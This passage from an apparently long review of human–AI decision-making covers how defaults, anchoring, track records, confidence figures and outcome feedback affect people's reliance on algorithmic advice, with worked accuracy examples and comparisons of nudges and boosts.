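| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers |
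|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Probability | 75.8% | 37.5% |

People who read the explanations agreed with the AI more often but caught fewer than half as many of its errors, so measuring only agreement would make the explanations look better. Accuracy rose from 24.6% without the AI to between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and the study found no statistical evidence that adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer improved accuracy further.

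### Showing the advice first

People who see advice before forming a view may anchor on it instead of on their own answer. *First Impressions* (2026) tested this with AI product summaries and customer reviews. The AI summary moved people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews, but the reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second. The study measured attitudes and intentions to buy, so it can't show whether people who read the AI summary first made better choices.

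*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier research on the two orders. People who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, but overrely on it more often. One study it cites found no significant difference in accuracy, which could happen if people who see the advice first gain as much from good advice as they lose from bad advice.

In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato (2022) found that asking radiologists to answer before seeing the aid's advice did not lengthen the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's suggestions a weight of about 0.51, and they anchored on them more strongly when they had to hurry. Doctors in busy clinics may therefore accept advice often for reasons unrelated to its quality.

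### How large are the effects of nudges in general?

Most nudges have much smaller effects than the best-known success, automatic enrollment in US retirement plans. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* describes a study in which automatic enrollment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%.

Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 means that the average person with the nudge scores higher than about 67% of people without it, compared with 50% if the nudge had no effect.

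Mertens and colleagues noticed that studies with positive results were more likely to reach print, but they called this publication bias moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several models of the bias:

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* | Corrected *d*, most precise results only |
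|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as rewording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The correction lowers the estimated effect most for framing, which belongs to the information group. The data for that group are at least 10 times as likely if the average effect is zero as if it is not. For structural nudges the evidence is inconclusive, and the average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to almost 0.5. Maier and colleagues also found that effects vary a good deal within most groups, so some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero.

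Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They are pessimistic about nudges but make an exception for defaults, based on a 2019 meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. Another meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 effects and with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. ("Sludge" is friction that makes a choice harder.) It also estimates the effect of making an option inconvenient at 0.67, from just five effects. Requiring a reason for overriding an aid is roughly this kind of intervention.

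The research-methods blog Data Colada argues that the 447 results are too different to average. The criticism is fair for anyone designing a decision aid, because an average over cafeteria layouts and pension forms can't predict the effect of a pre-filled diagnosis.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided publication bias in another way, by obtaining every trial, published or not, run by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that apply behavioral science in government. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

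*Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes a recent test of nudges in electronic patient records that encouraged doctors to follow a guideline for older people with diabetes. Adherence rose by about 5 points in a pilot at two clinics, but the full randomized trial found no effect. The nudges did not involve an AI, but a designer might add the same kinds of prompts and reordered lists to one.

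### A trial with cancer doctors

The general evidence suggests that nudges have modest effects, but one of the best trials of nudges with a prediction tool found a large effect. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tried to get oncology clinicians to talk more often with seriously ill patients about their prognosis and wishes. Many of these conversations never take place because doctors correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

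An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Each week, clinicians received a list of up to six high-risk patients with upcoming appointments and an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. By default, they also got a text message on the morning of each visit, and had to tick a box to opt out. The clinics started at different times in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison.

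In a trial of 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients, the share of visits with a recorded conversation rose from 3.6% to 15.2% among high-risk patients. The adjusted increase was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5).

Manz and colleagues suspect that the opt-out texts had the largest effect, but their trial can't separate it from the effects of the other parts. Clinicians in the comparison periods had already been getting emails comparing their records with their colleagues' for about a year, but they had not seen the algorithm's list. The trial therefore tested the predictions and nudges together, and some of the gain may come simply from knowing which patients were at risk.

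*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026) gives some reason to think that the prompts mattered. In this kidney transplant trial, doctors had to open a separate tab to see the AI's estimate. The report identifies this extra step as a barrier and recommends active alerts, citing the oncology trial as support. Prompts don't always produce such large gains, though. In *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial of similar nudges with 4,450 patients, nudging both clinicians and patients brought only a marginal improvement over an active control group.

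Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* that the conversation rate for high-risk patients was 13.5% after 40 weeks, up from 3.4% before the nudges. Conversations with patients the algorithm had not flagged also rose, from 0.9% to 3.0% of visits. Clinicians may have started to think about risk for themselves, which would be a boosting effect, but the weekly emails, which counted conversations with all patients, could also have caused the rise.

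The main outcome in both reports was the number of conversations, and neither shows that clinicians became better at recognizing when the algorithm was right. The algorithm picked out sicker patients, as 35.2% of those it flagged died by the end of the study, compared with 3.4% of the others. Most flagged patients were still alive, but a conversation about their wishes was unlikely to harm them, and Manz and colleagues consider such conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. Raising use is a reasonable goal when acting on a false alarm does so little harm, but it would be a poor goal for an aid that recommends surgery.

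Patients showed some sign of benefit. The share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last two weeks of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Hospital deaths, intensive care and hospice use did not change.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked how much control over a forecast people need before they will use an algorithm. Participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a math test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

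In the first study, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did. In the second study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 points, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. Giving people some control therefore increased their use of the model, but the amount of control made little difference.

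Participants in another group saw the model's forecast for each student and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8 points on average, compared with 19 points for people who did not see it. This looks like anchoring, and it helped here, since no one in the group that saw the forecasts had an average error above 28 points.

The third study tested whether people would stay with the model after seeing it make mistakes. They made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done and chose a method for ten more. More than 80% in every group chose to use the model in some form. The average errors in the second round were:

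| Method chosen | Average error, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

People chose their own method, so the rows may cover different kinds of people. But Dietvorst and colleagues also randomly offered people either limited or unlimited adjustments, and those offered limited adjustments did better. Their adjustments did not detectably improve the accuracy of the model's forecasts. The benefit came from keeping people close to a model that was much more accurate than they were.

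Unlike the oncology trial, these studies measured accuracy directly, and it improved. But the setting favored acceptance, because participants had the same facts as the model and so had little chance of spotting a "broken leg". A doctor who has examined the patient may know something the aid doesn't, and a 10-point limit would stop her from fully acting on it.

### What is extra acceptance worth?

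In the earlier 70/80 example, the aid is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements and the person in 14. Suppose the person accepts 30% of the aid's answers at random, and a default raises this to 80%. Accuracy rises from 73% to 78%, because each extra 10 points of acceptance adds 1 point of accuracy. The person now accepts 19.2 of the 24 right answers, up from 7.2, but also 11.2 of the 14 wrong ones, up from 4.2.

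A 50-point rise in acceptance is more than even automatic pension enrollment achieved. If a nudge raised acceptance by 8.7 points, as is typical in academic journal studies, accuracy would rise by less than 1 point. With the 1.4-point rise from the government trials, accuracy would rise by about 0.14 points. A gain this small can be worthwhile if the nudge is cheap and the aid handles millions of cases, but it would be hard to detect in a single clinic.

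The gain depends on the aid being right more often than the person when they disagree. If the figures were reversed, with the person right in 24 disagreements and the aid in 14, the same default would lower accuracy by 5 points.

For some decisions, it isn't clear what the right answer is. The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) used advice from two AI models given identical information. GPT-4 Turbo recommended aggressive portfolios and GPT-4o recommended more conservative ones. If a pension provider made the AI's portfolio the default, savers would take more or less risk depending on which model the provider picked.

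### Nudging only when the aid is confident

A program can also use defaults selectively, filling in the aid's answer when the aid is confident and leaving the field blank when it isn't. Suppose that in the 70/80 example the aid is confident in 20 of the 38 disagreements. It is right in 17 of those 20 and in 7 of the other 18. The person accepts 30% of the aid's answers without a default and 80% with one.

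| Where the default applies | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.2 of 24 | 4.2 of 14 | 73% |
| Everywhere | 19.2 of 24 | 11.2 of 14 | 78% |
| Only where the aid is confident | 15.7 of 24 | 5.7 of 14 | 80% |
| Only where it is confident, but its confidence is uninformative | 13.5 of 24 | 7.9 of 14 | 75.6% |

The reply is good if the aid's confidence is reliable, because the limited default then gives higher accuracy than the general one and lets through about half as many errors. If confidence is unrelated to who is right, the limited default is worse, because it is as likely to drop good advice as bad.

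An aid's confidence has to be reliable when the aid and the person disagree, not just on average. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, it was almost useless in those cases. Even when the confidence is accurate, how often the aid is right in a disagreement depends on the user. An aid that is right in 90% of its confident cases is usually right when it disagrees with the 70% user of the earlier example. But if the user is also right in 90% of those cases, the aid is right in only half of the disagreements, and a default gains nothing.

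A better rule would therefore depend on the person's mistakes as well as the aid's confidence. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) proposes an algorithm that gives a recommendation only where unaided decisions go wrong so often that advising the opposite can only help. This requires records of what people decided without the aid and how those decisions turned out, which many organizations don't have. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026) uses a second model to hold back predictions that are likely to be bad. The study found that this can improve the joint performance of clinicians and AI, but it simulated the clinicians' reactions. Under one rule, the simulated clinicians accepted every prediction for elderly or seriously ill patients and 20% of the rest.

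Real users may react to an aid that withholds advice in ways that a simulation doesn't capture. Wolczynski and colleagues gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For about half of them, the AI gave advice every time. The others were told that it would advise only when its input would be useful, and it withheld advice on two of the early decisions. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two. Among people who rated themselves as financially expert, those with the selective AI accepted 53.3% of this advice, compared with 38.2% of those with the constant AI's advice. Among everyone else, acceptance was lower with the selective AI (68.1% versus 73.4%), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

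Self-rated experts tend to underrely, so an aid that gives advice less often may influence the people whom a default influences least. Wolczynski and colleagues think that it spares them the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against their own judgment. But the AI withheld advice at random and gave only sound advice, so the experiment tested how people respond to a selective aid, not whether confidence is a good basis for selection. Participants could also accept advice without improving their decision, because each question had two equally good answers, and on the last two decisions the AI recommended the other one to anyone who had already picked a good answer. Exploratory results suggest that the self-rated experts' accuracy did rise, but this needs a trial with an aid that is sometimes wrong.

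## Do outcome feedback and track records teach people when to rely on an aid?

Defaults and framing can raise acceptance, but they don't show users which advice to accept. To work that out, users have to learn how accurate they and the aid are, and which kinds of case each gets wrong. In the 70/80 example, knowing the two overall accuracies is enough to justify always following the aid. Users can do better only if they recognize cases where the aid tends to be wrong and they tend to be right.

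Four kinds of information could help:

| Information | Example | What it can teach | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | The user sees the right answer after each decision | The aid's accuracy, the user's own, and where each fails | Any summary, so the user has to keep count |
| Overall track record | "Right in 80% of cases" | The aid's accuracy | Where the aid fails and, on many displays, how the user compares |
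| Record by type of case | "Right in 90% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones" | Where the aid fails | Differences between cases of the same type |
| Confidence figure | "Right in 7 out of 10 cases like this one" | How likely this answer is to be right | Whether the user would do better |

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Outcome feedback can make underreliance worse. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed this in five studies, in which 2,367 participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's.

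In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They saw information about real past applicants and forecast how each had ranked among their classmates. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers, another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's over ten rounds, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model was more accurate, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it.

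In two more studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average errors were 90% to 97% larger than the model's, compared with 15% to 29% in the business school task. Seeing the model perform still made people less willing to use it. The same thing happened when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation. In the remaining study, 206 people saw both their own results and the model's, and the aversion appeared under three bonus rules.

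Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model do better. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. So the results don't arise just because people happened to see the model do badly, either.

After the first study, participants estimated how often each method came within 5 percentiles of the truth. The last row gives the real rates, calculated from the bonuses each method would have earned:

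| Group | Estimate for the model | Estimate for own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 47% | 37% |
| Saw own results | 48% | 27% |
| Saw model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Saw both | 37% | 32% |
| Real rate | 18% | 14% |

People without feedback greatly overestimated the model's performance. Feedback made their estimates more accurate, and those who saw both sets of results still rated the model slightly above themselves on average. Yet across the studies, most people who had seen the model perform chose the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people generally picked the model only if they were more confident in it than in the human, and most of those with equal confidence picked the human. It seems that inflated expectations of the model had been offsetting a preference for human judgment, and that most people followed this preference once feedback corrected their expectations.

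This suggests that a user can learn the right facts about an aid and still make a worse choice. But participants had to pick one method for all the paid forecasts, so the studies can't show whether feedback helped them tell good advice from bad. More flexibility might also have led more people to choose the model, as it did in the 2016 experiments, where participants could adjust the model's forecasts.

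### When feedback raises use

In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) found that a longer run of feedback increased the use of an algorithm. In each of 40 rounds, 143 students either predicted whether a share price would rise or fall or left the prediction to an algorithm. They knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time. Intuitive guesses would be right about half the time, so always delegating would earn about €14 and always guessing about €10. After every round, students saw what they had earned and how they would have done by always delegating.

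The students chose the algorithm 25% of the time in the first five rounds, 42% in the next five and 51% in the last 20. Their use of it stopped rising about halfway through, even though delegating every time was the best strategy. Everyone received the feedback, so we can't rule out that some students delegated more only because they were tired. But the running comparison may have helped, because it showed students how much they were losing by relying on their own guesses.

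A single conspicuous failure can undo this kind of progress. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) tracked adoption of advice over simulated trading days. Adoption of an algorithm's advice started at about 58% and rose until it was 16 points above adoption of a human's advice. Adoption of the algorithm's advice fell to 54% after it failed on day 7, then recovered to 65% by day 10.

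Participants in the 2015 studies believed that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, so an aid that visibly improves might change their minds. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers when they had no experience of them, but not after seeing them make mistakes. Showing people that an adviser could learn counteracted this effect. Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, similarly found, in experiments with 905 people, that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both showed improvement.

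In *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), labeling an algorithm "learning" was enough to raise its use across five studies with 1,167 participants. The label works like framing, since it gives users no way to check how accurate the algorithm is now. An aid that has improved from 50% to 70% accuracy, for example, is still less accurate than one that has stayed at 80%.

People don't always trust an aid more when they see it improve. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image detection system's mistakes trusted it less than people who only watched, whether or not its accuracy changed. Those who saw it improve were more likely than those who saw no change to agree that it was updating correctly, but changes in accuracy had no significant effect on trust.

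### Stated and observed accuracy

Most users get a single accuracy figure from the aid's maker and then learn from their own experience, without ever seeing a run of test cases. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine the stated figure with their experience in three experiments with nearly 3,800 participants. People predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

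In the first experiment, some people learned that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others received no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 predictions, a screen showed each person their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. Before this screen, people who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's answers more often. Afterwards the stated figure mattered much less, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1%.

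People's final answers agreed with the model's more often after the screen, even in the group that had expected the model to be 95% accurate and then saw that it was 80% accurate. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves, since only 3.4% of them had matched or beaten it.

The format may explain the difference from the 2015 studies. Yin and colleagues showed two totals side by side and gave no feedback on individual predictions, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the errors one at a time. Consistent with this, in *Knowing About Knowing*, He and colleagues describe a study in which people's preference for algorithmic advice declined when they saw a series of past results instead of an average. But the tasks and the choices also differed, so this explanation remains a guess.

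The third experiment shows that a short track record can mislead people. The model was right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases, depending on the group, and then made identical predictions for every group in the next 20. In those later cases, people who had seen 55% accuracy relied on the model less than the other groups did.

People can also misread a stated accuracy. In a deception-detection task, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that any accuracy figure increased trust in the machine, even 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost eliminated this effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made an AI system's accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve reliance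 or results.

A newer experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests the same. Participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they answered only 49.8% of questions correctly when given its answers. If the 76% held for the questions they saw, they would have scored much higher by copying the AI. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

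### Confidence in the single case

An aid's overall record can't show people when to override it, but a confidence figure for each prediction might. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

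When people could see the AI's confidence, they switched to the AI significantly more often when its confidence was above 80%. When they couldn't, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. Everyone received the right answer after each of 20 training cases and 40 test cases, but this outcome feedback apparently did not teach them which cases were difficult for the AI.

The confidence figures did not make the final answers more accurate. People already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence was high. They also found the cases difficult when its confidence was low, so relying on their own judgment in those cases gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures may help more when the person has knowledge the AI lacks. The experiment had only nine people in each version, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

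*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested more detailed AI advice on individual cases, including explanations and a breakdown by type of input. "Appropriate reliance", the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. People followed the AI more often but were no better at telling its good advice from its bad. The AI was right in 75% of cases, so people would have scored higher by always following it than they did with any version of the display.

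Designers who want to show a language model's confidence can ask the model to state it, or ask the model the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that the counts matched the model's accuracy more closely than its stated confidence did.

### Feedback on a chatbot's advice

Chatbots argue for their answers, which could make their errors harder to notice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether feedback helps, using GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that the company has since retired. Students answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the largest experiment, with 420 students, the assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four discussions or in none of them. In the fifth, it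 argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure about. (Half of the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a discussion.)

This table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after the fifth discussion:

| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after each discussion | 67% | 21% |
| No feedback | 38% | 48% |

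With feedback, students learned to resist a bad assistant. Without it, they couldn't tell a good assistant from a bad one, and the difference between 38% and 48% was small enough to be due to chance. But two thirds of the students who had seen the assistant answer four questions correctly then accepted its wrong answer on the fifth. That record was a reason to trust the assistant more, and nothing in the feedback could have shown them that the next answer would be wrong. Feedback improved their overall level of reliance but did not make them selective.

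Jones and colleagues also found that students' reliance on the assistant tended to start high and fell only when they saw evidence of errors. For people like these, feedback mainly corrects overreliance. It might work differently on trained professionals, who start with more confidence in their own answers.

### How many cases does a user need?

Even a user who draws the right conclusions from feedback needs a lot of it. In the 70/80 example, assume that errors are independent and that the aid scores +1 when only it is right, −1 when only the user is right, and 0 otherwise. These scores have probabilities of 0.24, 0.14 and 0.62, so the aid's average lead per case is 0.10, with a variance of 0.24 + 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.37.

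After *n* cases, the aid's lead averages 0.10*n* and has a standard deviation of √(0.37*n*). Using the normal approximation, a 95% chance of seeing the aid ahead requires

0.10*n* / √(0.37*n*) = 1.645, so *n* = 1.645² × 0.37 / 0.10² ≈ 100.

A user who learns the outcomes of five cases a week would need about 20 weeks. After only 10 cases, there is about a 60% chance that the aid is ahead, an 18% chance of a tie and a 22% chance that the user is ahead. More than one user in five would then have first-hand evidence for the wrong conclusion that they do better than the aid.

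The number depends heavily on the details:

| Situation | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| User 70%, aid 80%, independent errors | About 100 |
| User 75%, aid 80%, independent errors | About 375 |
| User 70%, aid 80%, but both usually fail on the same cases | About 50 |
| User 70%, aid 80% on a type that makes up a tenth of all cases | About 1,000 in total |

The third row uses the earlier example, in which only the aid is right in 15 cases out of 100 and only the user is right in 5. The better judge is easier to identify when the two make more of the same errors, because fewer disagreements favor the worse one by chance.

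The last row shows the hardest problem for outcome feedback. To learn when to override an aid, people have to learn about particular types of case, and few people see enough cases of each type. An organization can pool its staff's cases to measure the aid's accuracy on each type, but pooling doesn't show how accurate any one user is.

People learn how accurate an aid is faster from numerical forecasts than from yes-or-no answers, because the size of each error is also informative. This partly explains how most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could see the model's advantage after only 10 or 15 forecasts.

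### Missing and late outcomes

The calculation assumes that users learn the outcome of every case. In practice their own decisions often determine which outcomes they see. For example, suppose a loan officer and an aid disagree about 100 applicants, and the officer always goes with their own judgment:

| Aid's advice | Officer's decision | Cases | Aid right | Does the officer see the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
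| Lend | Refuse | 50 | 45 | No |
| Refuse | Lend | 50 | 20 | Yes |

The aid is right in 65 of the 100 disagreements. But the officer sees only what happened to the 50 loans they made, and the aid was right about 20 of those. The officer could reasonably conclude that their own judgment is better and keep overriding the aid. Overriding is a good policy when the aid advises refusing but costly when it advises lending, and the officer won't discover this difference through more experience.

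*Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, a Neuroscience News report, describes Professor de Véricourt's research on people wrongly overriding machines. People who learn only from whether a machine's predictions prove correct may keep making this mistake, even if they don't particularly distrust machines.

Acting on advice can also hide whether it was right. If an aid warns of sepsis and the doctor treats the patient early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Users who let the aid decide often don't record what they would have done themselves, so they don't learn how accurate their own judgment is.

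Delay also distorts an aid's track record, because some mistakes come to light sooner than others. A biopsy can expose a false alarm about cancer within days, while a missed cancer may take years to appear. An aid that flags more patients than the doctor does will therefore look worse in its first year than it is. By the time the missed cancers appear, the aid may have changed.

Jones and colleagues point out that people who consult chatbots often get no clear feedback. The results of financial or career advice may take years to arrive, a failed job application can have many causes, and some personal or political questions never have a definite answer.

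Organizations can correct some of this by recording users' first answers, as judge-advisor experiments do, and by leaving recent cases out of the record until both kinds of mistake have had time to appear. A lender could also approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the aid would accept and the officer would refuse. This costs some money in bad loans, but it provides the outcomes that the officer never sees. A hospital could not treat patients at random this way, but it could have a panel of specialists review a random sample of cases.

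### What an honest display needs

A display can do much of the counting that users can't do for themselves. Here is a hypothetical one for a radiologist, using the earlier example of 60 disagreements:

| Cases where you and the aid disagreed | Number | Aid right | You right | Likely range for the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 42 | 18 | 57–80% |
| Clear scans | 45 | 38 | 7 | 71–92% |
| Poor-quality scans | 15 | 4 | 11 | 11–52% |

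*January to June 2026, current version of the aid. Another 14 disagreements have no confirmed outcome yet.*

The most important part of a track record is how the aid's accuracy compares with the user's, because the aid's accuracy alone doesn't tell users whether to defer. The most useful cases to show are those where the user and the aid disagree, since deferring doesn't change the answer when they agree. This comparison requires users to answer some cases without help, as Yin and colleagues recommend.

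**The sample size and the uncertainty** stop users from reading too much into a few cases. An aid that is right 80% of the time can easily get from 13 to 19 cases right out of 20. The range in the table is the 95% confidence interval for the share of disagreements in which the aid is right. For clear scans it is well above 50%, so the radiologist should normally defer. For poor-quality scans the radiologist has done better so far, but the range just includes 50%, so 15 cases are too few to show whether the radiologist or the aid is more often right. The designer should also choose the types of case in advance, because anyone who divides a record in enough ways will find some group in which the aid looks bad by chance.

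A track record's date and the version of the aid it covers show whether the record still describes the aid in use. The record should also include the number of unconfirmed cases, because omitting them without saying so can make the aid look better or worse than it is.

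## What happens when nudges and boosts are tested against each other?

Researchers have tested nudges and boosts against each other only a few times, and neither has consistently worked better. No published experiment seems to have compared the two for reliance on AI or statistical advice yet. The existing comparisons cover flood insurance, gambles, energy use and hand hygiene, so they can't show which would help a radiologist who ignores her software. They are more useful as a guide to what a fair trial would need.

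### More demand or better judgment?

In *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, Bradt (2019) found that nudges worked better than a boost. The 320 participants, recruited online, imagined owning a $300,000 coastal home with a 1% chance each year of a flood causing $75,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $75,000 = $750 a year, or $62.50 a month. Participants stated the most they would pay for insurance, from $0 to $125 a month.

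The control group read only the annual risk. The boost group learned how to read a probability as a frequency, then saw the risk as both 1% and 1 in 100. The informational nudge group also read that the chance of a flood over 30 years was about 26%. The emotional nudge group saw the same 30-year figure with photographs of floods and a description of recent hurricane damage.

| Group | Willing to buy | Average offer per month, everyone | Average offer per month, willing buyers |
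|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 89% | $58.30 | $65.39 |
| Boost | 81% | $49.63 | $60.97 |
| Informational nudge | 89% | $61.15 | $68.68 |
| Emotional nudge | 99% | $71.46 | $72.51 |

The emotional nudge group offered about $22 a month more than the boost group (95% confidence interval $7 to $37). The informational nudge group offered $11.50 more than the boost group, but that difference could be due to chance.

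Bradt's aim was to increase demand for insurance, and by that standard the emotional nudge worked best. The ranking changes if the aim is for people to pay a price that reflects the risk. Among willing buyers, the boost group's average offer was $1.53 below the expected loss, while the emotional nudge group's was $10.01 above it. Among all participants, the informational nudge group's average was closest. These averages don't show which group judged the risk best, because a group in which half the people offered $0 and half offered $125 would average $62.50, exactly the expected loss. A cautious homeowner may also have good reason to pay more than the expected loss. Similarly, acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether an intervention helped people judge when to rely on a decision aid.

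The labels are also debatable. Bradt suspects that the boost lowered demand because "1 in 100" drew attention to how small the risk was. If so, the boost worked partly as a nudge away from insurance. The 30-year figure resembles a short-term boost, because it gives people the result of a calculation few could do in their heads (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

### Better choices or just more risk?

Boosts did better than nudges in two studies of gambles. *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty* (Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri, 2019) reports trials with 1,009 Americans and 414 Serbians. A typical question offered $200 for certain or a 25% chance of $910. The gamble is the better choice on average, because its expected value (the average payoff over many tries) is 0.25 × $910 = $227.50. One nudge displayed each option's expected value, while the boost taught people to calculate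 it themselves.

In the American trial, the boost worked best for choices about gains and the nudge for choices about losses. But the gamble was the better option in every question about gains, and the sure amount in every question about losses, so people who had only become more willing to gamble would have scored higher on gains without judging any better. The Serbian trial included a question about gains with small real payoffs, and 46% of the boost group chose the better option, compared with 24% of the nudge group and 28% of people with no help. None of the interventions had a clear effect on choices about losses in Serbia.

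*Boosting promotes advantageous risk-taking* (Folke, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 389 Italian participants and fixed this flaw by making the gamble better in half of the questions and the sure amount better in the other half, for both gains and losses. The boost group made the most good choices, followed by the nudge group and then the control group. The boost led people to take more good risks without taking more bad ones. The boost group's lead was largest when the gamble was better. When the sure amount was better, the boost group still did better than the control group, and about as well as the nudge group or slightly better.

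This is the closest result in these comparisons to selective reliance. But the participants made hypothetical choices just after the lesson, and every number they needed was on the screen. Folke and colleagues acknowledge that testing the boost on such a simple calculation may overstate its benefit. A person using a decision aid usually doesn't know the probability that its advice is right in a given case.

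### Unequal effort and implied recommendations

The boost and nudge groups in these gambling studies differed in more than what they learned. In the Italian experiment, the nudge group read a short explanation and then saw the expected values beside each question. The boost group had to calculate three expected values correctly before continuing. The boost group did better, which is odd because the nudge group was given the answers. Perhaps doing the sums persuaded people that expected value mattered. Some people who disliked arithmetic may also have given up, which would have left a more numerate boost group because the analysis covered only people who finished. In the American trial, the boost group was the smallest, with 235 people compared with 254 to 263 in the others, though that gap could easily be due to chance.

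In the American and Serbian trials, Franklin and colleagues taught the boost group to calculate expected values and then told them to choose the option with the higher value. The group that saw the values on screen received no such instruction, so the instruction may account for some of the boost's advantage.

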